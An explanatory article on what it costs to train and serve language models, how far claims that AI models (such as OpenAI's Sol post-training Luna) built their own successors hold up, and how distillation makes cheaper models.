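# Using AI models to build cheaper, more capable successors, and what that does to the economics of frontier AI

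## What it costs to train and run a language model

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its makers set billions of numbers inside it, called parameters, by training it on enormous quantities of writing. The finished program can answer questions, write software or work through longer jobs by itself. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The companies behind them, OpenAI and Anthropic, need specialised chips both to train the models and to run them for customers. Their strongest models now also do part of the engineering. They rewrite the software that serves users, run experiments and help to train smaller successors. How much cheaper this can make AI depends on what the companies spend their money on.

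Language models read and write text as tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words, and providers bill per million tokens. The online primer *Understanding AI* gives the example of "unbelievable", which a model might read as "un", "believ" and "able".

### Paying once, and paying per answer

Training starts with pre-training, the largest stage, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token and the training software adjusts the model's parameters after each batch of predictions to reduce the errors. Post-training then shapes the model's skills and behaviour, often by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. Running the finished model to produce output is called inference.

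Reiner Pope, who heads the chip startup MatX, estimates the arithmetic needed to train and run a model in *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served* (Pope and Patel, 2026), a blackboard lecture for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Pre-training takes about six, because the computer must also work backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change. Running a model on three tokens therefore takes about as much arithmetic as pre-training it on one.

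Training is a one-time cost, the same whether a thousand people use the model or a billion do, while the cost of running the model, called inference, grows with every answer. For widely used models, Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, put the cumulative cost of inference close to the initial cost of training, and in some cases above it.

Developers can spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run. A smaller model trained for longer may match a larger one trained briefly, and it costs less to run. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, an older rule of thumb that accounts only for training costs, a model should be trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, or two trillion tokens for a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time. Pope estimates that frontier developers train on roughly a hundred times that amount. The estimate depends on guesses about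 traffic and one rumoured figure, so the factor of a hundred deserves little weight. The reasoning behind it is sounder. A company that expects to serve trillions of tokens should spend more on training than the Chinchilla rule implies, because this makes each token cheaper to serve.

The same reasoning applies to replacing a model. Suppose, for illustration, that a successor costs $100 million to train and saves 20 cents per million tokens. It pays for itself after 500 trillion tokens, which takes just under four months at 50 million tokens a second, Pope's guess for the traffic of a single popular model. A little-used model might never recover its training cost.

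### Where the serving cost comes from

A provider rents or owns chips by the hour, so the cost of a token is the chip time it takes up. Two jobs fill that time. The chip must do the arithmetic, and it must fetch the model's parameters from memory in order to do it. Pope treats the two as running side by side, so that the slower one sets the pace:

- arithmetic time = batch size × active parameters ÷ the chip's arithmetic speed
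- memory time = (size of all parameters + batch size × conversation length × stored bytes per token) ÷ the chip's memory speed
- cost per token = the larger of the two times × chip rent ÷ batch size

Active parameters are those the model uses for a given token. Many large models contain separate blocks, called experts, and route each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek V3 has about 700 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active for any one token. The amount of computation per token depends on the active parameters, but the hardware still has to hold all the parameters in memory.

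Batch size is the number of requests that the chips process together. The chips must read the parameters from memory once per pass, however many requests the pass serves, so a larger batch spreads the cost of that read over more requests. Pope estimates that the cost per token can be a thousand times higher without batching. The benefit ends once the arithmetic takes longer than reading the parameters. On most current chips, that happens at a batch size of about 300 multiplied by the ratio of total to active experts, which is about 2,400 requests for a model that activates an eighth of its experts. Operators generally use somewhat larger batches because real hardware falls short of the ideal.

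A seller therefore needs steady demand to serve a model cheaply. Pope calculates that a system with 2,000 requests in each batch and about 64 passes a second produces about 128,000 tokens a second, perhaps a thousandth of the traffic Google had announced for its Gemini models.

The second part of memory time, reading the KV cache, does not shrink with batching. The cache holds intermediate results for every earlier token in a conversation. Each conversation has its own cache, and the model has to fetch it again for each new token. Long conversations therefore cost more per token than short ones, even on a busy server.

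*DeepSeek R1 — GB200 NVL72 vs H100 Performance per Dollar*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, compares one model on two generations of Nvidia hardware. On the older H100, a million tokens cost $0.59 when about 95 requests shared the machine and each user received 54 tokens a second. To give each user 100 tokens a second, the operator had to cut the load to about 16 requests, and the cost rose to $2.18. The newer GB200 costs its owner more, at $1.86 an hour per chip compared with $1.17 for the H100, but it was much cheaper per token, at $0.08 and $0.11 per million in the same two cases.

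Those hourly figures are what a very large owner pays. Renters pay more, and their price moves with the market. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows the H100 renting for about $2.80 an hour in the first quarter of 2026. By 7 September, the trading platform Ornn put the price at $3.28, up 22% in a month, according to 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. A 22% rise almost cancels a 20% saving from better software.

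Cost also depends on utilisation, the share of the hardware's capacity that does useful work. *Inference Arithmetic*, an explainer that ends by advertising a discounted service for requests that can wait, puts real systems at 20–50% of their theoretical peak throughput. Poor software can push utilisation far lower. SemiAnalysis found that DeepSeek's V4 model ran so badly on AMD's chips at release that engineers were able to make it more than 100 times faster within 26 days. The speedup was largely due to the poor starting point, so it is a weak guide to how much a mature system could still improve.

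Idle servers also add to the cost of running a model, because rent is charged around the clock. Over one day in February 2025, DeepSeek used 278 servers at the peak and 226.75 on average, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*. The company moved spare machines to research and training when demand dropped.

### One server, worked through

A server with eight chips at $3 per chip-hour costs $24 an hour. If it generates 20,000 tokens a second, or 72 million an hour, a million tokens cost $24 ÷ 72, or about $0.33. These round numbers are illustrative, but they are close to a real case. The Decoder reported that DeepSeek's eight-chip servers each generated about 14,800 tokens a second, at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, which comes to $0.30 per million tokens.

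Now suppose that a typical task takes 10,000 tokens, and change one thing at a time.

| Change | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20,000 | $0.33 | 0.33 cents |
| A model half the size | 40,000 | $0.17 | 0.17 cents |
| Software that runs 25% faster | 25,000 | $0.27 | 0.27 cents |
| Answers 40% shorter | 20,000 | $0.33 | 0.20 cents |
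| All of these together | 50,000 | $0.13 | 0.08 cents |

The estimate for the first change assumes that halving the model's size doubles its output, which is roughly right for short conversations. In long ones, reading the stored results for earlier tokens accounts for much of the memory traffic, and those results don't necessarily shrink with the model. In the software row, a 25% gain in speed lowers the cost per token by 20%, because the same rent covers 25% more tokens.

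Shorter answers reduce the cost per task but not the cost per million tokens, so anyone who tracks only the per-token figure will miss the saving. Developers pursue this saving. For example, OpenAI's *The builder's guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes each of the company's model generations since GPT-5 as an attempt to handle longer tasks with fewer tokens.

The savings multiply because each applies to the cost left after the others. Cuts of 50%, 20% and 40% together bring the task down to 24% of its original cost. For a company that has already made two of these cuts, the third lowers the remaining cost by the same percentage but saves less money than it would have alone.

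### Cost, price and what the customer gets

Serving cost is what the provider spends to run the model, and price is what the customer pays. The margin between them can be small, large or negative. Erdil compared a simple cost model with the market for two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, and found that sellers charged less than twice the cost of renting the chips. DeepSeek calculated that it would have made a theoretical profit of 545% of its costs on that February day if it had billed every token at the full rate for its R1 model, which it did not do. These margins differ so much that nobody can infer a company's costs from its prices alone.

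In everyday language, "cost" can mean either what a customer pays or what the developer spends. In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI announced that its small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, "will cost 80% less", referring to the price customers pay. The same announcement credited AI-assisted software work with a 20% reduction in OpenAI's cost of serving, which is far too small to account for the price cut by itself.

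A model with a lower price per token can also cost more per task. The software developer Simon Willison tests new models by asking for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle. In *Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna...*, Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, on its highest setting, twice reached the limit of 128,000 output tokens while still reasoning and stopped without producing a picture. At $20 per million tokens, 20% below the previous version's rate, each failed attempt cost $2.56. A model with twice the price per token would have cost 40 cents if it had finished in 10,000 tokens.

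The most useful measure for tracking progress is cost at fixed capability, the lowest cost of reaching a given score or finishing a given task at a given date. It can fall even if every company's best model stays as expensive as before, because this year's cheap model can match last year's best. OpenAI claims that Luna performs comparably to the leading models of a year earlier at about 6% of the cost per task. The comparison is OpenAI's own and is based on what customers pay. It also depends on the test, since two models with equal scores on one benchmark may differ widely on other work.

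### Why the bill has three rates

Providers charge separately for input, output and cached input. On 22 September 2026, Willison's price table listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol at $2 per million tokens of input, $10 for output and $0.20 for cached input.

Output costs more than input because a model writes one token at a time, and each token requires another pass through the parameters. Input is available all at once, so the chips can process thousands of tokens in a single pass and fetch the parameters only once. The speed of that pass depends on arithmetic and hardly at all on memory. Pope takes the fivefold gap between the two prices as a sign that memory speed heavily limits how fast a model writes. This conclusion holds only if prices follow costs, which he thinks competition encourages.

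Cached input is text that the model has already processed. The provider stores the results and reloads them, which avoids nearly all the arithmetic. The provider still pays for storage and retrieval, and the usual discount on cached input has been around 90%.

For a single question the discount hardly matters. For an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor, it can decide the bill, because the model receives the whole history of the job again at every step. Imagine an agent that starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code and calls the model 50 times. Each call writes 500 tokens, and between calls a tool returns 1,500 more. With perfect caching, at the GPT-6 Sol rates, the job looks like this:

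| Kind of token | Number | Rate per million | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 93,500 | $2.00 | $0.19 |
| Cached input | 3,356,500 | $0.20 | $0.67 |
| Output | 25,000 | $10.00 | $0.25 |

The total is $1.11, but it would be $7.15 without the cached rate. Real agents come near this pattern. Willison reports that in long agent sessions, more than 90% of input tokens are billed at the cached rate. DeepSeek's cache supplied 56% of its input on one day in February 2025.

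Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, goes further and puts cache reads at 96–99% of total token spending in coding work. That range fits their share of tokens better than their share of spending. In the example above, cached input makes up 97% of the tokens but 61% of the charge, so a 75% cut in the cached rate would lower the bill by 45%, not the 70–75% that Woolf derives. That is still a very large saving, and many price comparisons leave out the cached rate.

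### The argument in five claims

OpenAI says that its strongest GPT-5.6 model, Sol, rewrote the low-level programs that run on the company's chips, ran hundreds of experiments and monitored training, all within what OpenAI calls a "human-led process". The company passed savings on to customers and added that "the gains can compound". The announcement reflects a longer argument about the economics of AI, and any step of that argument could be wrong even if the others are right.

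1. AI can do the work of making a successor. Carrying out a plan that engineers have drawn up is one version of this; choosing what to build is a harder one.
2. The result is cheaper at equal or better capability. A model with a lower rate per token does not qualify if it fails more often or needs many more tokens to finish.
3. The gains feed the next round. A 20% saving lowers the bill for good, but it compounds only if the improved system makes the following improvement easier to find.
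4. The savings reach customers. A provider could keep them as margin, and it could also cut prices for reasons that have nothing to do with its costs, such as a rival's offer.
5. Lower prices raise total use. Whether the demand for chips rises as well depends on how strongly customers respond, which economists measure as the price elasticity of demand.

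## What it means for a model to design its successor

When a company says one AI model made another, it could mean several things. The older model may have written training data for the newer one. An engineer may have let it start a training job that people had planned in every detail, or it may have worked out a new training method. Whether AI can make a successor depends on which of these jobs the company means.

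### Degrees of involvement

Engineers use the word "recipe" for the plan for a stage of training. It includes the data and practice tasks, the training method, the way of scoring answers, and settings such as how much each step may change the model's parameters. Much of it is written in configuration files that the training software reads. The table below is ordered by how much control people give up, from least to most.

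| Involvement | What the model contributes | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying training data | Example answers, or grades for another model's answers | Everything about the training itself |
| Running a job | Starts the training and checks for faults | The whole recipe |
| Adapting a recipe | Changes an existing recipe to suit another model or other chips | The method, the goal and the new model's design |
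| Inventing a method | A way of training that nobody had specified | The problem and the measure of success |
| Choosing goals and architecture | The whole project, including what to build and how its parts fit together | Nothing that the project depends on |

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". To meet that definition, a system must choose goals and architecture without people. The Decoder's article *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* uses the term for a feedback loop in which each round of gains makes the system better at improving itself.

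AI development can be automated without creating feedback, in which each generation of models speeds up work on the next, and feedback can occur without full automation. An AI system could run a whole training programme by itself and produce a model no better than the one it started with. A company whose staff still make the large decisions could work faster with every generation because its tools keep getting better. Feedback matters more than automation for the cost of AI.

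The table ranks roles by how much control the model has, which is a poor guide to their economic value. A model that only supplies training data makes no design decisions, but its answers may improve the successor more than any skill at launching training jobs would.

### What Sol did for Luna

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026 in three versions: the flagship Sol, the cheaper Terra and the cheapest, Luna. In the launch presentation, OpenAI said that Sol had post-trained Luna on its own. The company said a researcher had used a "fairly under-specified prompt" in Codex, its coding agent, to ask Sol to find the right training configurations, pick suitable chips, launch the training script and check that everything was running correctly. Kathy Shi, an OpenAI researcher, said that a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work, and that "the automated researcher is pretty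 close".

Jason Liu, another OpenAI employee, soon clarified that most of the configuration already existed, because OpenAI had used it for Sol's own post-training. Sol had to adapt that setup to a smaller model and run the job. Liu still called it "a huge deal", since the work would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks.

Liu's account suggests that Sol adapted an existing recipe to train Luna. That takes some skill, because a smaller model usually needs fewer chips and a different way of dividing the work among them, and settings that suit a large model can train a small one badly. But Sol presumably inherited the parts that take longest to develop, such as the practice tasks and the software that scores them. Its work also began only after pre-training, the largest stage of Luna's training.

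Outsiders suspected that Sol had done even less. *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, by the blogger thezvi, reprinted an exchange that began when Tejal Patwardhan of OpenAI posted that Sol had "post-trained luna!" Nikola Jurkovic asked whether Sol had just taken a configuration, made small changes to a scheduling file and started a run, in a controlled setting apart from Luna's real post-training. Ted Sanders of OpenAI replied that Sol had not come close to rebuilding the company's infrastructure or data, but that it had done "much more" than start a run, and that skilled employees used to manage the task.

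Sanders did not say whether that run produced the Luna that customers use. Liu's estimate of the time saved suggests real work rather than a demonstration, but it doesn't settle the matter. thezvi's verdict was "impressive but overstated".

Other readers of the prompt, which OpenAI had shown with parts blacked out, came to similar conclusions. Latent Space's *OpenAI launches GPT 5.6 Sol/Terra/Luna, Codex becomes ChatGPT superapp* (2026), a digest of that day's posts, quotes one commentator who guessed that Sol was writing graders and small configurations on top of training software that OpenAI's engineers had already built. Another poster, aidan_mclau, said it was routine to have GPT-5.6 carry out an entire run of reinforcement learning, the kind of post-training that rewards successful attempts. Both can be right, because a model can complete a whole run inside a mature system that it could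 not have designed.

OpenAI's own documents don't support crediting Sol with more. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, lists the sources of training data as the public internet, material from partner organisations, and information from users, human trainers and researchers. It also mentions some synthetic examples for biology safety training but doesn't name the model that wrote them. OpenAI found that Sol and Terra "often collapse to a narrow set of strategies" and cannot yet reliably design a full post-training recipe for different models and aims. The company rated all three models below its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR, an independent evaluation group, judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research.

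### What two researchers' time is worth

Two people working for two weeks put in four person-weeks of labour. If a staff researcher costs OpenAI $1 million a year in pay, shares and overheads, that labour costs 4 ÷ 52 × $1 million, or about $77,000. It would cost about $38,000 at $500,000 a year, and about $231,000 at $3 million.

Using Sol probably cost far less than the researchers' pay. At Sol's launch prices, the 50-call agent session in the earlier example would cost about $3, so 300 such sessions would cost about $900, little more than 1% of that pay.

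Even so, $77,000 is a small sum in AI training. At $2.80 per chip-hour, the price of renting an Nvidia H100 in early 2026, it would pay for a thousand chips for a little over a day. It is less than a tenth of one per cent of the $100 million assumed earlier for training a successor. If saved wages had been the only benefit, the Luna job would have barely changed the cost of AI.

The two weeks saved could be worth more than the wages. In the same example, the successor saves $10 a second once it is in service, so releasing it two weeks earlier would save about $12 million, more than 150 times the labour bill. OpenAI would gain this only if post-training was holding up the release, and in July 2026 something else was. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the US government had asked OpenAI to limit the first launch to around 20 approved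 organisations.

The freed researchers could also work on something else. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), reports that this kind of delegation had spread by July, with the share of research computing spent on running coding models growing 100-fold in six months. During internal testing of GPT-5.6, the average researcher's daily output tokens were more than twice the highest level reached with GPT-5.5. These figures measure how much staff used the models. OpenAI conceded that they "do not measure research progress on their own", and a researcher can use many tokens on experiments that fail.

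### Cheaper and more capable than which model?

Luna is a smaller model than Sol in the same GPT-5.6 family. It costs less than Sol and scores lower, so Sol did not make a model more capable than itself. The fairer comparison is with GPT-5.5, the flagship that the GPT-5.6 family replaced.

| | Luna | Terra | GPT-5.5 | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch price per million tokens, input / output | $1 / $6 | $2.50 / $15 | $5 / $30 | $5 / $30 |
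| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, version 4.1 | 51.2 | 55.0 | 54.8 | 58.9 |
| Agents' Last Exam (long professional tasks) | 50.3% | 50.4% | 46.9% | 52.7% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 58.5% | 68.3% | 72.5% | 83% |
| Finding details in texts of 256,000–512,000 tokens | 41.3% | 89.6% | 81.5% | 91.5% |

The Intelligence Index combines ten tests of reasoning, coding and professional work. Luna scores 3.6 points below GPT-5.5 on the index, at a fifth of the price per token. Terra scores 0.2 points above GPT-5.5, a difference too small to be meaningful, at half the price. Terra is therefore the clearer example of a cheaper model with equal capability, but OpenAI's story about Sol concerns Luna.

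Performance also varies widely between tasks, which an average doesn't show. Luna beats GPT-5.5 on long professional tasks but does much worse on hard mathematics, and it scores about half as high on very long texts. A law firm that needs a model to search hundreds of pages of contracts at once could not replace GPT-5.5 with Luna, whatever the price.

Cost per task is a better check than price per token. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis evaluated the models for OpenAI before release, and its *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) put the average Intelligence Index task at $1.04 for Sol, $0.55 for Terra and $0.21 for Luna, each at its highest effort setting. GPT-5.5 had the same token prices as Sol and used slightly more output tokens, about 16,000 per task against 15,000, so its tasks probably cost a little over a dollar. Luna's fivefold advantage seems to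 hold here, but it may shrink elsewhere. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, OpenAI estimated that Luna nearly matched GPT-5.5's best result at "less than half" the cost.

Terra was poor value even within its own family. In *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026), Artificial Analysis found that for every effort setting of Terra, some setting of Luna or Sol scored higher at no extra cost, or scored the same for less. Luna cannot reach Terra's top score of 55, so for a buyer who wanted GPT-5.5's performance at the lowest cost, the better choice must have been Sol, the large model, on a lower effort setting, rather than the medium-sized Terra on a high one.

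These figures show that the family was cheaper to use than GPT-5.5, but not how much of the saving came from Sol's work. There is some reason to think that little of it did, because four companies reached similar costs at about the same time. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Luna at $0.21 per task, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at $0.26 and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 at $0.31 had, within eight days of one another, all undercut the $0.32 that Z AI's GLM-5.2 had set a week earlier. Some of these companies may also have used AI to build their models, but low cost alone is not evidence that they did.

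The comparison holds only at launch. OpenAI cut Luna's price to $0.20 and $1.20 three weeks later, as Willison noted. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Luna vs Grok 4.3* now gives Luna 38 points, but it uses version 4.3 of the index, which has a different set of tests, so the score doesn't mean the model got worse.

A cheaper successor helps build the next model only if it can do the developers' work or if the money it saves pays for more research. Luna scored 41.9 on OpenAI's index of self-improvement skills, level with GPT-5.5 and 16 points below Sol, so OpenAI would be unlikely to give it the next training job. In July 2026, Sol's work had produced something to sell, and any help it gave to later research would have come through revenue or the chips it freed.

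### What the companies say about self-improvement

Anthropic said that nobody had reached full recursive self-improvement. Favaro and Clark called it "not inevitable" but thought it could come sooner than most institutions were ready for. They wrote that Anthropic's engineers now give its model Claude a goal and let it choose the method. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, but it was much weaker at choosing goals than at writing code.

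The best example in the essay of a model inventing a method comes from an AI safety project that Anthropic published in April 2026. The project tested whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured the gap between what the weak supervisor could do alone and what the strong model could do when trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of that gap in roughly a week. Agents running on Claude designed their own experiments, shared findings with one another and closed 97% of it, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing.

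At the salary assumed above, two researchers cost about $38,000 for a week, so the agents were cheaper as well as more successful. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized commercial models, and a method has to work at that scale to save a company money.

Anthropic also tried to measure Claude's judgement. Its staff picked 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A second copy of Claude, which was shown how the session ended, compared Claude's suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated the suggestion from Anthropic's strongest model better 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. Improving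 on researchers' mistakes makes the models useful assistants, but their judgement is not good enough to direct research.

Anthropic's point in the essay was that setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work, and that people still do it. The Decoder summarised the essay differently, as saying that people make only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, expects people's role in setting direction to change. The newsletter writer mtslive reports in *6/4* that Clark puts the chance of fully autonomous AI research by the end of 2028 above 60%.

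Companies have financial reasons to talk this way. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic published its essay while preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. Sina Finance's *Google DeepMind executive* (2026) reports that in August Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, described the industry's record capital spending as essentially a bet on recursive self-improvement. Shareholders who worry about that spending will want signs that the bet is paying off. Anthropic's essay is more credible than most such statements because it includes results that count against its own forecast.

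Google offered much less detail. It released Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September 2026, and its announcement, *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*, credited "long-running agentic loops designed to recursively evaluate and refine the underlying models". Shunyu Yao, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called the release "one small step for model, one giant leap for RSI" (recursive self-improvement).

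Shao (2026) observed in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* that this went further than Google's earlier statements. In May the company had applied the phrase "self-improvement loop" to two agents that built and played a game, and in August it had described three agents helping to train a robotics model. Now it was talking about Gemini itself. But Google did not say what the loops had changed. To "refine" a model could mean adjusting a few settings or finding a new training method, and Google published nothing like OpenAI's prompt or Liu's correction that would let an outsider tell which.

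Google cited its rapid releases as a sign of progress, with 3.8 Flash arriving three weeks after 3.7. Shao's reporting suggests more ordinary explanations for the pace. Small models take less computing to modify, so several teams can try different changes at once, and Google had moved researchers and chips into coding since the start of the year. Its larger model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was due in June and had still not appeared, which is some reason to doubt that the loops were as powerful as Yao's remark implies.

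Gemini 3.8 Flash was more capable than its predecessor, 3.7 Flash, but it was not cheaper to use. Google kept the price per token the same, but Shao reports that at the high effort setting the new model cost about 40% more per task because it wrote 30% more and took more steps. It still cost much less than Anthropic's larger Claude Opus 5 on DeepSWE, a test of making working changes to existing software. Both models passed about 74% of runs, at $2.36 per task for 3.8 Flash and $11.84 for Opus 5.

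*GPT-6来了，立摘ASI坐标系今日金牌* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reported that Ramp, a financial software company and Anthropic customer, had let Claude Fable 5.1, released the day before, work for 38 hours without a break. Partway through, the model reportedly found wrong labels in the training data, corrected them, ran six sets of experiments and wrote up the conclusions. Spotting bad data and deciding what to test go beyond following a fixed recipe, and such work fills much of a junior researcher's week. The report gives neither a score for the resulting model nor the cost of the 38 hours, so it does not show whether the result was better or cheaper than what Ramp's own staff would have made.

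## Making a cheaper model from a larger one

Companies could turn an expensive model into a cheaper one long before any language model could run a training job. Their main method is distillation, in which a smaller model, the student, learns from the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Engineers can also remove parts of a finished model and then restore the lost performance, sometimes using a search program to select which parts to remove. None of these methods needs an AI agent, so they give some idea of how much companies could save before agents took over any of the work.

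### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Before a language model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. In ordinary pre-training, the model learns only which token came next. A student can learn more from each position, because the teacher's probabilities also show which other tokens would have been plausible there and which implausible.

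Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, explained this with pictures. A good image classifier will hardly ever take a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is still far more likely to do that than to take it for a carrot. Those ratios contain much of what the classifier has learned about how things resemble one another. When the probabilities are tiny, though, they barely affect training. Hinton and his co-authors enlarged them by dividing every logit by a number T, the temperature:

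- probability of token i = exp(logit of i ÷ T) ÷ the sum of exp(logit of j ÷ T) over all tokens j

Suppose three tokens have logits of 6, 3 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 95%, 4.7% and 0.2%. At a temperature of 3, they become 67%, 24% and 9%, so the student gets a much clearer signal about the two unlikely tokens. The student uses the same temperature during training, which reduces this loss:

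- loss = −T² × the sum over all tokens of (teacher's probability × log of student's probability)

The distillation loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. A higher temperature T weakens the training signal by a factor of about T², so developers multiply the loss by T² to restore it. This correction matters when they combine the distillation loss with the ordinary loss for predicting the true next token. After training, they set the student's temperature back to 1.

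The 2015 experiments used networks that are tiny by current standards. On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was trained to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74, which closed about nine-tenths of the gap. In another run, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training examples. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what they look like from the teacher's uncertainty about other digits. The researchers reached that figure by correcting one setting using the test itself, so it somewhat overstates the student's performance.

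To match a teacher's probabilities, the developer has to be able to read them, so the teacher is usually the developer's own model or an open-weight one. Matching can also take a lot of compute, because the teacher has to process all of the student's training text. With a student of 10 billion parameters and a teacher of 100 billion, training the student takes about 60 billion operations per token and running the teacher takes about 200 billion. A developer who plans to train several students can run the teacher once and store its probabilities for all of them.

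### Training on written answers

A simpler method is to have the teacher generate answers and train the student on them as ordinary text. Because the developer needs only the text, a company can distil a rival's model without the rival's cooperation. The teacher has to generate each answer token by token, which is slower and more expensive than processing existing text, but the developer can reuse the answers to train any number of students.

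The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method with its R1 reasoning model, training six open-weight models, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, on 800,000 examples that R1 had helped to produce (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The researchers also trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter base model, one on R1's answers and the other by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, the copy trained on R1's answers solved 72.6% of the problems and the other copy solved 47.0%. R1 itself solved 79.8%.

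Creating the training examples took 5,000 chip-hours, or $10,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rate of $2 an hour. At the same rate, all of R1's post-training cost $294,000.

How much cheaper the students are to run depends on whether computation or memory is scarce. R1, like DeepSeek V3, uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, while the 32-billion-parameter student uses all of its own, so the student does only about 14% less arithmetic per token. The big saving is in memory. An operator can fit the student on far less hardware and doesn't need R1's enormous traffic to serve it efficiently. For a busy provider, the 14-billion-parameter student is a better choice. It scored 69.7%, only three points below the 32-billion-parameter student, with less than half the arithmetic.

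Distillation doesn't always win by so much. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares DeepSeek's results with those of a similar experiment by the French company Mistral. DeepSeek's distilled model averaged 71.55 across four tests, while the one trained by reinforcement learning averaged 58.45. In Mistral's experiment, the averages were 60.71 and 58.91.

### Letting the student write

A student that learns only from a teacher's answers never practises recovering from its own mistakes. If it makes an error early in a long solution, it has to continue from a position that the teacher's examples rarely contained, and further errors become more likely. On-policy distillation avoids this by training the student on its own writing:

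1. The student writes an answer, or part of one.
2. The teacher reads the answer in a single pass and reports how probable it would have found each token.
3. Each token gets a score, the log of the teacher's probability minus the log of the student's.
4. The training software makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher would have given it 2%, the score is log(0.02 ÷ 0.5), or −3.2. If the teacher would have given it 80%, the score is +0.5. Averaging the scores and reversing the sign gives an estimate of the reverse KL divergence, which measures how far the student's behaviour is from the teacher's and is zero when they agree.

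Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) shows how a teacher model scored a student's answer to a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The student treated the question as arithmetic and didn't account for the ice melting. The teacher gave its lowest scores to the tokens that began this mistaken reasoning. It barely penalized the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the preceding text.

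Reinforcement learning would have marked the same attempt only as right or wrong, without locating the mistake. The more detailed feedback from on-policy distillation saves a lot of computing. Alibaba trained a Qwen3 model to 67.6% on the AIME with 17,920 chip-hours of reinforcement learning, and to 74.4% with 1,800 chip-hours of on-policy distillation. At $2.80 an hour for an H100, the reinforcement learning would cost about $50,000 and the distillation about $5,000.

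Thinking Machines Lab reproduced the effect on an 8-billion-parameter model. Raising its AIME score from 60% to 70% took a ninth of the computing that training on more written answers would have needed, or a thirtieth if the teacher still had to generate those answers. Nobody ran the longer training, so both figures depend on extrapolation and are less reliable than Qwen's measured hours.

In another of the company's experiments, researchers trained a model by reinforcement learning, then distilled the result into a fresh copy of the original model. The copy matched the trained model's performance with 50 to 100 times less computing. Most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into searching for a strategy that works, and distillation skips that search. Training the teacher still requires it, so distillation lowers the cost of copying a discovery into other models but does little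 to lower the cost of making the discovery.

| Method | What the developer needs from the teacher | Main cost besides training the student |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | Probabilities for every token of a training text | One teacher pass over the text |
| Written answers | Text only | The teacher writes each answer token by token |
| On-policy distillation | Probabilities for text that the student wrote | The student writes, and the teacher reads each answer once |

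A teacher's probabilities can normally be compared with a student's only if both models use the same tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a system for post-training large models, explains that the two models' designs can differ. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) extends on-policy distillation to models from different families, which would let developers choose from many more teachers.

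Much of the work in 2026 adapted the method to agents, which have very long histories. *SWE-OPD* (2026) covers coding agents, whose histories can exceed 128,000 tokens. Its method keeps the teacher's scores only for the few tokens to which the student gave the highest probabilities at each position. If the student writes 10,000 tokens with a vocabulary of 150,000, keeping scores for only the top 20 tokens at each position reduces the total from 1.5 billion scores to 200,000.

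On long tasks, the teacher's scores can also be misleading because, as *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) points out, it scores each token without seeing how the task ends. An agent could write sensible-looking commands in the wrong folder and get good scores throughout, even though it fails the task.

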